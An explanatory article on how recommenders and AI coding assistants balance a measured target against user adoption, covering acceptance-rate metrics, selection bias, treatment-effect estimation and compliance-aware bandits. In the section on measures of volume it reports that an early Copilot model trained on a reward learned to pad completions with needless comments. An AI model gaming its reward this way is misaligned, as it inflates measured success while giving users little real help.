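# Recommendations that users may decline: balancing the measured objective against adoption

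## What a recommender aims at and why users decline

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large pool to show a particular person. Streaming services use recommenders to suggest films, shops use them to suggest products, and some public employment offices now use them to suggest vacancies. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can show items to someone who has not entered a query. Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, sums up the aim of most research in the field as "find good items". In practice, researchers train a model on records of past behaviour to predict how relevant each item will be to each user.

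*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that most large commercial systems broadly share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, fairly crude procedure then narrows the pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A more careful model scores each candidate. The score typically combines, with different weights, the predicted chances that the user will respond in various ways (such as sharing the item or lingering on it) and other signals, such as the credibility of the source. The user sees the top-scoring items, often after a final reordering that compares them with one another to avoid showing too many similar items.

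Job recommenders share a common principle, which Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*. The system computes a score S(i, j) for job seeker i and every vacancy j, sorts the vacancies by score, and shows the top k. In the paper's trials with the French public employment service, k was ten. Recommenders differ in what the score predicts. One at the Swedish employment service predicted clicks, the one at the job site CareerBuilder predicts applications, and a Danish one, which suggested occupations rather than single vacancies, aimed at hires. These different targets can put quite different jobs at the top of the list.

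An AI assistant's suggestion resembles a recommendation on a smaller scale. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, guesses how the code continues and shows the guess as dimmed "ghost text" at the programmer's cursor. According to GitHub, the programmer can accept all or part of the suggestion, dismiss it, or keep typing. Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* likewise describes the user reviewing each suggestion and deciding whether to accept it. The assistant often shows one option instead of ten, and it writes each suggestion anew, whereas a job site retrieves adverts from a database. But in both cases a person decides whether to act on what the system suggests.

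Users decline many of the recommendations they receive. French job seekers applied to fewer than 1% of the vacancies that Bied and colleagues' algorithms recommended. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites an earlier study of Copilot in which developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions they saw. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reports a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%.

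The figures vary between studies. Two papers tracked what happened to review comments that AI agents wrote on proposed software changes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that human developers resolved or otherwise addressed about 71% of the comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers accepted only 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. The papers covered different tools and projects, and they also counted differently. The first relied mainly on whether somebody had marked the thread as resolved, while the second included only comments that drew a reply.

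### The basic terms

A few terms are easy to confuse, so this section defines them using a job advert, a diet plan and a line of code as examples.

The *target* is the measured quantity that designers built the system to raise. For an employment office that recommends job adverts, the target might be the number of hires.

*Adoption* means that a user acts on a suggestion, for example by applying for an advertised job. Researchers also call it adherence, compliance, take-up or acceptance. "Adherence" comes from medicine. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet quote the World Health Organization's definition, which covers medication, diet and lifestyle changes. Medical adherence is a matter of degree, since a patient can follow two-thirds of a diet.

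Among users who see a suggestion, the *adoption rate* is the share who act on it. If adoption means pressing the key that inserts a proposed line of code, and 30 of every 100 programmers who see the line press the key, the rate is 30%. Counting only the lines still in place a week later would probably give a lower rate for the same programmers, so an adoption rate is hard to interpret unless its author says which act was counted.

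The *value if adopted* is the average amount of the target that results when users follow the suggestion. If the target is weight loss and people who keep to a diet plan lose six kilograms on average, the plan's value if adopted is six kilograms, regardless of how many people keep to it.

The *fallback* is what a user does after declining a suggestion or receiving none, and the result. For example, a programmer who dismisses a suggested line of code writes her own. If her own line would have been just as good, the suggestion saves her some typing at most, however readily she accepts it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model the fallback as a "baseline policy", which is whatever the decision-maker does now, such as the current standard of care in a hospital.

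A *proxy* is a measured quantity that stands in for one that matters but is hard to measure. For example, clicks on a job advert are a proxy for interest in the job. Stray and colleagues observe that most metrics are proxies. They define *engagement*, the quantity at the core of most commercial recommenders, as a set of ordinary user behaviours that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or a third party. The correlation can be poor. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in large volumes, mostly record quick emotional reactions, so a model trained on them learns what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection.

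*Welfare*, finally, is how well off users are by their own considered preferences. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes these from revealed preferences, which are shown by what people pick from the options they have noticed. Considered preferences are what people would pick if they were well informed, had more to choose from and could resist temptation. If someone wants to eat less sugar but taps on every cake recipe, a diet app that learns only from her taps will serve her badly. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) represents such a person with two utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes), one for her true preferences and one that determines what she picks.

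Economists call the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do the *inversion problem*. It arises even without weakness of will. In Bied and colleagues' model, a sensible job seeker applies whenever applying is worth the trouble. Her application therefore shows that she expected some gain, but not how large, and her welfare depends on the size of the gain.

### Why people decline

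Four reasons account for most refusals, and several can apply at once. The suggestion may be risky or hard to carry out. A job application takes an evening to write and may be rejected, and a strict diet takes months of restraint. The suggestion may also leave out something the user values, such as a short commute when the system scores vacancies only by the chance of a hire. The user may know something that the system has no data on. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe how warehouse packers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, fitted some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm had recommended, because the algorithm ignored the fact that some goods fold or compress. Finally, the user may distrust the system, sometimes out of a general preference for human judgement that psychologists call algorithm aversion.

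A record of only acceptances and refusals does not distinguish the four cases, although their consequences differ a good deal. The packer who chooses the smaller box has improved on the recommendation, while the job seeker who skips a promising vacancy because the form is too long has probably lost by it. The mix of reasons also varies by setting. In AI code review, for instance, Cynthia and colleagues found that developers most commonly left comments unresolved because the agent was plainly wrong or had mistaken a deliberate design decision for a fault.

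### Five exercise plans

Few users may take the advice that would help them most if it is hard to follow or looks wrong at first sight. In *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020) named the two sides of this dilemma. *Goal-directed* advice is more likely to get each person who follows it all the way to the goal, while *adoption-directed* advice attracts more followers.

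They put the choice to people recruited online in the United States, using scenarios about catching a flight, investing for retirement, training for a 5-kilometre run and living more healthily. In one version of the flight scenario, an app could show the driver either a long detour that gave a 90% chance of catching the plane but that only 15% of users would take, or a more direct road that gave a 15% chance but that 90% would take. A milder version used 60% and 45% instead. Every scenario stated that a user who followed neither piece of advice had only a 1% chance of success.

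Of the 817 people whose answers the researchers kept, 81% preferred to show the goal-directed advice. The share was highest for the flight, at 90%, and about 74% for both the run and the healthier lifestyle. These are opinions about a hypothetical screen, so they reveal little about what users would do. Designers may learn more from a check question in the same study, which described a screen offering a 50% chance of reaching the goal and asked what share of users would follow it. The correct answer was that nobody could tell from the information given, but 444 of the people recruited got it wrong, so it is evidently easy to confuse the chance of reaching the goal with the share of users who follow the advice.

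Suppose a fitness app can show each user one of five exercise plans. The target is fitness, measured in points on an agreed scale, and adoption means keeping to the plan for twelve weeks. A user who declines carries on as before and, for now, counts as gaining nothing.

| Plan | Adoption rate | Value if adopted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 |
| E | 20% | 8 |
| B | 30% | 7 |
| C | 50% | 3 |
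| D | 45% | 2 |

Plan A might be a strenuous daily programme and plan C a brisk walk after lunch. Fewer people keep to plan D than to plan C, and those who do gain less. Plan C therefore *dominates* plan D, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If only adoption and value matter, the app has no reason to show D.

The other four plans involve a tradeoff. Moving from A to E, from E to B, or from B to C lowers the value per follower but increases the number of followers, and no plan in the table beats any of these four on both columns. Economists call such a set of options the Pareto frontier. A designer could multiply the two columns to give each plan a single score, but this requires assumptions about the fallback and treats a large gain for a few people as interchangeable with a small gain for many.

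### Three problems that look alike

The dilemma of plans A and C is easy to confuse with two other troubles, and the remedies are not the same.

This problem arises when the target is good but few people act on the suggestions that serve it best. Users of the fitness app want to be fitter, and plan A would work if they followed it, but nine in ten do not keep to it. The designer can reasonably look for a slightly less effective plan that many more people would follow, or for a way to make plan A easier to follow.

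A recommender's target may omit something that users care about. A job recommender that scores vacancies by the chance of a hire may fill its list with jobs that a person could get but would dislike. *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2022) gives the example of a hotel-booking site, which has an incentive to promote the hotels that pay it the highest commission, while the traveller wants the hotel that suits her best. If the site neglects her interest, she is likely to ignore its recommendations. Low adoption is then a sign of a poor target, and better persuasion would raise the adoption rate but leave users worse off. An accurate recommender can also have a poor target. Jannach points out that a system that recommends the latest *Star Wars* sequel to a devoted fan will make almost no prediction errors but be of almost no use, because the fan already knows about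 the film.

Optimizing for adoption alone produces the opposite pattern, in which users accept many recommendations but gain little from them. News sites can raise their click-through rates with clickbait headlines, as Jannach notes, but readers who find the article disappointing may stop trusting the recommendations. A coding assistant that proposed only closing brackets would have a high acceptance rate but help programmers little. Adoption is a tempting target because an acceptance can be recorded within seconds, while fitness, health or a working program may take months to measure.

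A designer cannot tell from the adoption rate alone which of these problems a system has. The rate may be low because users dislike the way the system pursues a good target, or because the target itself is bad. A high rate can result from success or from clickbait. Suppose the fitness app replaces plan A with plan C, and five times as many users keep to their plan. The change may be a sensible concession to what people will actually do, or a first step towards recommending whatever users accept most easily. The designer can only find out by continuing to measure fitness.

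## Measuring adoption

Before comparing the fitness app's plans, its designer must decide when a user counts as having adopted one. After the app shows a plan, the user may open it, tap "start", finish the first week and keep going for all twelve. Some users drop out at every step, so the adoption rate depends on which step the designer chooses. Suppose the app shows plan A, the strenuous daily programme, to 1,000 users, and plan C, the walk after lunch, to another 1,000.

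| Users who | Plan A | Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| saw the plan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| opened it | 900 | 750 |
| tapped "start" | 650 | 600 |
| finished the first week | 400 | 570 |
| kept to it for twelve weeks | 100 | 500 |

Plan A has a slightly higher start rate than plan C (65% against 60%), but at twelve weeks plan C leads by 50% to 10%. A designer who recorded only starts would wrongly conclude that people like hard exercise.

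Other recommenders also involve a series of steps. A job seeker, for example, sees an advert, clicks on it, applies, gets an interview, takes the job, and stays in it or leaves. The rate of under 1% among French job seekers is based on applications. A rate based on clicks would be higher, because people open many adverts without applying.

### Choosing the event and the denominator

Adoption should be measured by the same event that the value if adopted assumes. Plan A's ten points are the average gain of people who keep to it for twelve weeks. If the designer multiplies them by the 65% who tap "start", she gets 6.5 points for each user who sees the plan. The true figure is 1 point, assuming that people who give up gain nothing. The same mistake raises plan C's figure only from 1.5 points to 1.8, so plan A wrongly ranks above plan C.

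Late events are usually closer to the target, but they take longer to observe and are often rare. Someone testing a new screen layout cannot wait twelve weeks for every trial. She could instead count users who finish the first week, if she occasionally checks how well the first week predicts the twelfth. In the table, first-week completion ranks the two plans correctly but makes plan A look better than it is, because plan A keeps 40% of its users for a week and only 10% to the end.

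The denominator matters just as much. Plan C keeps 50% of the people who see it and 83% of those who start. The designer needs the 50% figure to predict what will happen if the app shows plan C to everyone. The 83% figure covers only people who had already chosen to walk, and it could rise because a duller description discouraged all but the most motivated people from starting.

Even "saw the plan" needs a definition, since an item can appear on a screen without anyone looking at it. The problem is acute for code suggestions, which may vanish at the next keystroke. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google handles this in the editor its own programmers use. Google counts a rejection only if the suggestion stayed visible for at least 750 milliseconds. Suppose programmers accept 45 suggestions, reject 55 that stayed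 visible that long, and type past another 50 before then. The acceptance rate is 45% under Google's rule, but 30% if every suggestion that appeared is counted.

### Four measures for code suggestions

The *acceptance rate* is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. It is the easiest measure to collect, but an accepted closing bracket counts as much as an accepted ten-line function. Tabachnyk and colleagues describe the process as a funnel in which opportunities are lost because the model is not confident enough, responds too late or predicts badly, or because the programmer does not notice the suggestion. The acceptance rate covers only the bottom of this funnel and leaves out the moments when the tool showed nothing.

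Counting *characters accepted* gives long suggestions more weight. Google divides the characters that programmers accept from AI suggestions by all the characters they accept, type or paste, excluding very large pastes. This share was 28.7% in March 2025, or 70.6% with all pastes excluded. These figures imply that about 29 of every 100 characters came from accepted suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Google's earlier public chart, in Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* (2024), left pastes out, so a reader who compared it with the 28.7% might think that programmers had started to abandon the tool.

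*Characters retained* are the accepted characters that are still in the file after a set time. They exclude code that a programmer accepts but deletes after reading it properly. Choosing the interval takes judgement, because most mistakes are probably still there after thirty seconds, and much good code will have changed for reasons unrelated to the suggestion after six months.

Finally, one can count *merged or released work*. Programmers usually submit a finished change as a *pull request*, which asks colleagues to review it and merge it into the project's shared code. The project periodically packages that code as a numbered release for users. Merges and releases are much closer to what an employer wants from a coding assistant, but they also depend on many other people and decisions, so it is hard to tell how much any one suggestion contributed.

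Details of the definitions can change all of these numbers. In Copilot's chat panel, GitHub counts a click on the Copy button as an acceptance but not a press of Ctrl+C, although both copy the same code. It includes edits by agents (tools that change files themselves) in lines added but not in lines suggested, so dividing lines added by lines suggested does not give an acceptance rate, and the result can exceed 100%. The counting rules also change over time. Until July 2026 the reports recorded zero suggested lines for Copilot's command-line tool, according to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026). The same update stopped newer versions of the tool from counting some edits twice. A customer who tracked a ratio of these fields that summer could have seen it jump even though the programmers' work had not changed.

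### How an acceptance rate rises without a gain

Suppose a coding assistant has 1,000 chances to make a suggestion. The current version uses them all, and programmers accept 300 suggestions of 60 characters each. A week later, 70% of those characters are still in the code. The developers try three new versions, with these invented results.

| Version | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Characters accepted | Characters left after a week |
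|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 18,000 | 12,600 |
| Shorter suggestions | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Fewer suggestions | 500 | 250 | 50% | 15,000 | 10,500 |
| Plausible but often wrong | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 30,000 | 12,000 |

All three new versions raise the acceptance rate from 30% to 50% but leave less code in place. The version with shorter suggestions offers 20 characters at a time, mostly text the programmer was about to type anyway. The plausible version gets the most characters accepted, but programmers delete 60% of what they accept, which takes time that none of the columns include.

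The version with fewer suggestions is harder to judge. Programmers get 2,100 fewer characters of lasting code, but they reject 250 suggestions instead of 700. Whether this is better for them depends on how much an unwanted suggestion disturbs them.

GitHub's engineers explain in *The road to better completions* that they built the original Copilot to get the highest acceptance rate possible, but later concluded that this could favour a large volume of short, simple suggestions. They now also track accepted and retained characters, speed and other measures, and report that a new model raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. *About Copilot usage metrics*, GitHub's guidance for customers, is less cautious and presents a high acceptance rate as a sign that suggestions are relevant and useful, even though the engineers had come to distrust that inference.

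Developers of other tools have also moved towards measuring the amount of code. Windsurf, which makes an AI code editor, argued in February 2026 that the true measure of a completion model is how much code it helps a person write or delete. That total depends on both the acceptance rate and the length of each suggestion, and a longer suggestion is more likely to contain something the programmer does not want. At Google, Tabachnyk and colleagues tried to raise the AI-written share of code while holding the acceptance rate steady as a check on quality and annoyance. Google's approach seems safer, because developers who measure only volume have little reason to keep a tool from pestering people.

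Measures of volume can also mislead. When GitHub trained a model by rewarding it for useful completions, an early version learned to write longer ones padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Comments do no harm to a program, so a busy programmer may well leave them in, and even the number of retained characters would then rise without much benefit.

Some published improvements resemble the "fewer suggestions" row. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a new completion model for the code editor Cursor made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). GitHub reported similar results for a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. In May 2025 the feature showed suggestions 18.8% less often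 and the acceptance rate rose 23.2%, which leaves the number accepted unchanged. In November it showed them 24.5% less often and the acceptance rate rose 26.5%, so the number accepted would have fallen by nearly 5%.

These releases addressed developers' complaint that GitHub's feature interrupted them too much. The rate at which developers hid suggestions fell by 20% in May and by about 26% in November. They got about the same help with fewer interruptions, but the acceptance rate alone gives the false impression that they got a quarter more help.

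A similar pattern can also occur when users accept more code. Google tested a version of its completion tool that gave the model more of the surrounding code. The tool became slower and showed 5% fewer suggestions, while the acceptance rate rose 5%. The number of acceptances must have stayed about level, yet the AI-written share of code rose 11%, presumably because the accepted suggestions were longer. Acceptance rates and suggestion counts alone are not enough to distinguish this result from Cursor's.

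### From accepted code to released software

Tabachnyk and colleagues call both the acceptance rate and the AI-written share proxies for productivity. For one tool, which edits code in response to a written request, they also measured how many reviewed changes developers later submitted. They compared about 36,000 Google developers who began using the tool during 2024 with about 18,000 who did not, tracking both groups from before the users started. Users submitted 17.5% more reviewed changes a month (95% confidence interval 15.9% to 19.0%), while active coding time per change did not shift significantly. Because developers chose when to start, some may have picked up the tool just as they entered a busy period of coding, and the effect was largest in the first two months.

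Two other studies follow the work further, but both define "adoption" much more loosely, as a developer starting to use an AI tool rather than accepting a particular suggestion.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed. The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, while interactive agents write and edit code alongside her. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

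| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With agents, developers changed more than eight times as many lines of code but published only a fifth more releases. The paper estimates that successive generations of tools, including agents that work unattended, together increased commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. It also covers four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any.

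Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review each change, test the product and decide when it is ready, and writing code faster does not speed up those steps. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer thinks some bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that people still do because AI does them badly. In the paper's model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without a matching amount of human work, and the higher the value, the more easily one can replace the other. The estimate comes from the same shrinking pattern it is supposed to explain, so it describes how severe a bottleneck would have to be to produce that pattern but does not prove that there is one.

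Other factors probably explain part of the gap. Agents tend to write wordier code, which would inflate the increase in lines. A team that publishes once a month will show no increase in releases, however much it adds to each one. The 20% increase in releases is also an average across quite different tools. It was 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for the two other interactive agents, with wide margins of error. The weak figures for app use could mean that the additional apps are poor or that people have not found them yet, and the paper leaves both possibilities open. Even so, lines of code are a bad guide to how much more software reaches users.

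*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found at a single company that the meaning of a late event can also change. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The share that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, so the firm reached its goal by its own measure.

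Between 2024 and 2026, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. A merge in 2026 was therefore less likely to mean that a colleague had looked at the code, but a count of merges doesn't show this change.

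The code does not seem to have become much worse. The firm did not undo a larger share of changes, and programmers did not just split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The researchers caution that these checks can miss defects that surface later, and that none of them measures the value of the added code. They are also unsure how much of the increase AI caused. Their main estimate is that a developer's output rose by 46%, but comparing developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI gives an average gain of about 14%. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

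### Partial and delayed adoption

With code suggestions, early events tend to overstate what the tool contributes. In hospitals, measures of adoption can understate it. Prescribing software often shows a warning when a doctor orders a drug that may react badly with another one the patient takes. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. A natural way to measure adoption is to count every override as a refusal, which makes the adoption rate one minus the override rate.

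A warning that two drugs may interact is advice to avoid a harm, and cancelling the order is only one way to follow it. The doctor may keep both drugs and lower a dose, or order a blood test to catch trouble early. She may also override the warning at midnight because the patient needs treatment right away, then change the prescription in the morning after talking to the pharmacist. The software logs each of these responses as an override.

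Suppose doctors override 90 of 100 warnings, so adoption appears to be 10%. If they order the appropriate test after 25 of those overrides and change the prescription within a day after another 10, they acted on 45 of the 100 warnings. Some of the remaining 55 warnings may have been pointless, for instance because the patient had taken both drugs safely for years. The log can also overstate adoption, if a doctor cancels an order and enters the same drug again ten minutes later.

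A hospital that wants to know whether its warnings work has to check the prescriptions and tests of the next day or two, as well as the doctor's immediate response to each warning, and have a pharmacist judge a sample of the overrides. It should also record partial adoption. A doctor who halves a dose has taken part of the advice, but how much protection the smaller change gives is a medical question, which the override rate doesn't measure. Logs also miss some of the advice that programmers follow. If a programmer dismisses a suggestion but sees from it which function she needs and types her own version, the log counts the suggestion as declined.

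## Estimating what a suggestion is worth when only some users follow it

The designer can count from the app's logs how many people kept to plan B for twelve weeks, but she still has to find out what the plan did for them. Comparing their fitness with that of users who saw the plan and declined it usually gives the wrong answer, because people who take up an exercise plan already tend to differ from those who don't. They may be younger, more determined or fitter to start with.

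Suppose 30% of users would keep to plan B if shown it. Without any plan, these users would score 53 points after twelve weeks, and everyone else would score 50. Plan B adds 7 points for those who keep to it. The designer shows the plan to 1,000 users picked at random and withholds it from another 1,000.

| | People who keep to plan B if shown it (30%) | Everyone else (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
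| Shown plan B | 60 | 50 | 53.0 |
| Not shown plan B | 53 | 50 | 50.9 |

Among users who saw the plan, followers score 10 points more than decliners, but they would have scored 3 points more even without the plan. This is *selection bias*. Comparing the followers with everyone who never saw the plan still overstates the gain, at 9.1 points (60 − 50.9). The bias can also understate the gain. If plan B appealed mostly to people who were 3 points less fit than the rest, the comparison with decliners would show a gain of only 4 points.

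Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* that people who choose to take the drug or vaccine in a trial tend to be healthier than those who refuse, and that workers who join a training programme may already be more productive. The app's designer could adjust for age and starting fitness, but not for determination, because she has no record of it.

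### The effect of the offer and the effect on adopters

Offering plan B at random avoids the problem because the designer can compare everyone who saw the plan with everyone who did not. Chance decided who saw it, so both groups contain about the same share of determined people, even though nobody can identify them in the group that did not see it. The group averages differ by 2.1 points (53.0 − 50.9). This difference is the *effect of the offer*, which medical researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. It averages over everyone who saw the plan, including the 70% who did not keep to it.

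Some users follow plan B only if the app offers it. Others would do the same exercises anyway, perhaps because a friend suggested them, and others will not do them whatever the app shows. The offer changes nothing for people who would always or never follow the plan, so their scores cancel out when the designer subtracts one average from the other. What remains is the share of users who follow the plan because of the offer, multiplied by their average gain. Dividing by that share gives the *effect on adopters*:

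effect on adopters = effect of the offer ÷ (adoption rate with the offer − adoption rate without it)

For plan B this is 2.1 ÷ (0.30 − 0) = 7 points. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called this quantity the local average treatment effect, "local" because it covers only the people whose behaviour the offer changes.

Subtracting the control group's adoption rate matters when people can adopt without an offer. In an American job-training trial that Ngo and colleagues cite, about 60% of the workers assigned to training took it, but so did roughly 2% of the control group, so the divisor is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* works through a case in which 10% of the treatment group refuse the treatment and 10% of the control group get it anyway, which leaves 80% who follow their assignment. The offer raises the average outcome by 40, so the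 effect on adopters is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

The calculation requires three assumptions. The first is that the designer makes the offer at random. If the app shows plan B mainly to people who seem likely to enjoy it, the groups differ from the start, which reintroduces selection bias.

The offer must also affect fitness only through adoption, and partial adoption breaks this assumption. Suppose the 70% who don't last twelve weeks still gain half a point on average from the sessions they complete. The effect of the offer then rises to 2.45 points, and dividing by 0.30 gives 8.2 instead of 7. A very strict definition of adoption makes this error larger, because more of the benefit from the offer goes to people who count as decliners.

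Finally, the offer must not put anyone off. Suppose it persuades 35% of users but irritates another 5%, who would have done the same exercises without it and now refuse. Adoption still rises by 30 percentage points. If everyone gains 7 points from the plan, the formula still gives the right answer. But if the irritated users would have gained 14 points each, the average effect of the offer falls to 0.35 × 7 − 0.05 × 14 = 1.75 points, and the formula gives 1.75 / 0.30 ≈ 5.8 instead of 7. Angrist and Imbens (1995) showed in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* that even a valid random offer does not identify a meaningful average effect without a further condition on how the offer changes participation.

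### People who need more persuading

Even if all the assumptions hold, 7 points is the average gain for people who keep to plan B when the app simply shows it to them. People who need more persuading may gain less if they skimp on the sessions, or more if they have been inactive for years.

Suppose weekly reminders raise adoption from 30% to 50%, but the additional followers gain only 3 points each instead of 7. A designer who assumed that every follower gains 7 points would expect offering the plan to be worth 3.5 points per user, but it would be worth only 2.7. She can measure the additional followers' gain before sending reminders to everyone by first sending them to a random half of the users who see the plan. Compared with the other half, these users average 0.6 points more and their adoption is 20 percentage points higher, so the gain per additional follower is 0.6 ÷ 0.20 = 3 points.

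Estimating the effect on all users, including those who would never adopt, requires a stronger assumption. In *Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Non-Compliance*, Oprescu, Cho and Kallus (2025) assume that among people with the same recorded characteristics, the gain from a treatment is unrelated to whether the offer sways them. They can then calculate the ratio for each type of person and average the results over the population. The assumption is strong for an exercise plan, since a bad knee that the app has no record of could affect both the gain and the decision. Bied and colleagues, studying French job seekers, instead combined random assignment with an explicit model of how people decide.

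The effect of repeated suggestions is even harder to estimate, because a user's response to one may determine the next one. *Dynamic Local Average Treatment Effects* (2024) extends the analysis of the effect on adopters to such sequences, for trials in which only people who are encouraged to take the treatment can get it.

### The cost in sample size

Low adoption also makes an effect harder to detect, because users who decline add random variation to a group's average but none of the gain. The table below assumes that the plan adds exactly 7 points for each user who follows it and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. The standard formula for comparing two averages gives the number of users needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

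| Adoption rate | Effect of the offer | Users needed in each group | Followers in the offered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 32 | 32 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 89 | 53 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 356 | 107 |
| 15% | 1.05 | 1,424 | 214 |

Halving adoption halves the effect of the offer. The number of users needed to detect that effect is inversely proportional to its square, so it quadruples. Guidance from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives the same rule. With 25% take-up, a trial must offer the treatment to 16 times as many people as it would with full take-up, and treat four times as many.

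Evaluating an ambitious suggestion can therefore require many users. Plan A's offer is worth only 1 point per user, so the designer would need about 1,570 users in each group.

The quadrupling rule holds only if the effect on adopters stays the same. If the reminders bring in people who gain 3 points, rather than the 7 that existing followers gain, the number needed for plan B falls from 356 to about 215 instead of to 128.

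McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, lists several remedies for low take-up, including a larger sample, more rounds of measurement and encouragement to participate. He also suggests advertising a programme widely and then drawing lots among the people who apply. The fitness app could ask users whether they would like to try plan B and show it to a random half of those who say yes. Suppose 40% say yes and three-quarters of them would follow the plan. The designer then needs only about 57 volunteers in each group, which means asking about 285 users. She learns nothing about people who would say no but might have followed the plan if it had appeared on their screen.

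Oprescu and colleagues also worked out what share of participants should receive the offer. If everyone complies, the experimenter should put more people in whichever group has the more variable outcomes. In their illustration, outcomes vary more without the treatment, so most participants should not receive the offer. As compliance falls, the best split moves towards half and half, because when hardly anyone accepts the offer, outcomes vary almost equally in the two groups.

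### Learning while recommending

In a fixed trial, half the users go without the plan until the trial ends. A *bandit algorithm* instead tries several options and, as results come in, shifts users towards those that work best. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because a gambler with a row of machines has to look for the best one while playing.

Researchers judge such algorithms by their *regret*, the total reward lost compared with choosing the best option every time. With a good algorithm, regret grows more and more slowly, and the average loss per user shrinks towards zero. If regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of users, the algorithm keeps making mistakes at about the same rate, however many users it has served.

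Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that the option they choose is carried out. If the app recommends plan B and the user goes for a walk instead, the designer has to decide which option to credit with the result. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) compares three rules: credit the recommended option, credit what the user actually did, or learn only from users who followed the recommendation.

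Crediting outcomes to the recommendation is safe because the usual guarantees still hold, but it can be slow because people who decline blur the differences between options. Crediting outcomes to what people did can be faster when a treatment works equally well for everyone, but it reintroduces selection bias. In one of the paper's examples, rich, healthy patients always take a treatment, while poorer and sicker patients take it only when a doctor prescribes it. Without the treatment, the rich would score 1 for wellbeing and the poor 0, and the treatment lowers everyone's score by 0.25. If more than a quarter of patients are rich, treated patients average above zero, while untreated patients, who are all poor, score zero, so the algorithm learns to prescribe a harmful treatment. Learning only from those who comply fails for the same reason, because rich patients who receive a prescription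 count as complying.

Della Penna and colleagues run three learners, one for each rule, and a fourth algorithm that learns which to use. Because one of the three is safe, they can prove that the combination keeps the standard guarantee up to a constant factor. In simulations based on data from the International Stroke Trial, the combination led to 9.2 more survivals than assigning treatments at random. A variant that uses the combination only when a standard algorithm is uncertain gained 8.9, and the best algorithm that ignored compliance gained 7.9. These improvements are modest, but the extra data on compliance may cost little to collect.

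*Instrument-Armed Bandits* (Kallus, 2017) shows that regret is ambiguous when people can refuse a recommendation, because a researcher can measure it over everyone who receives one or only over *compliers*, who would follow any recommendation. In one of the paper's examples, five-eighths of people are compliers. The rest take treatment 1 when the system recommends 1 or 2, and treatment 2 when it recommends 3.

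| Recommended treatment | Result for compliers (5/8) | Result for the others (3/8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −0.875 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | −2.125 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

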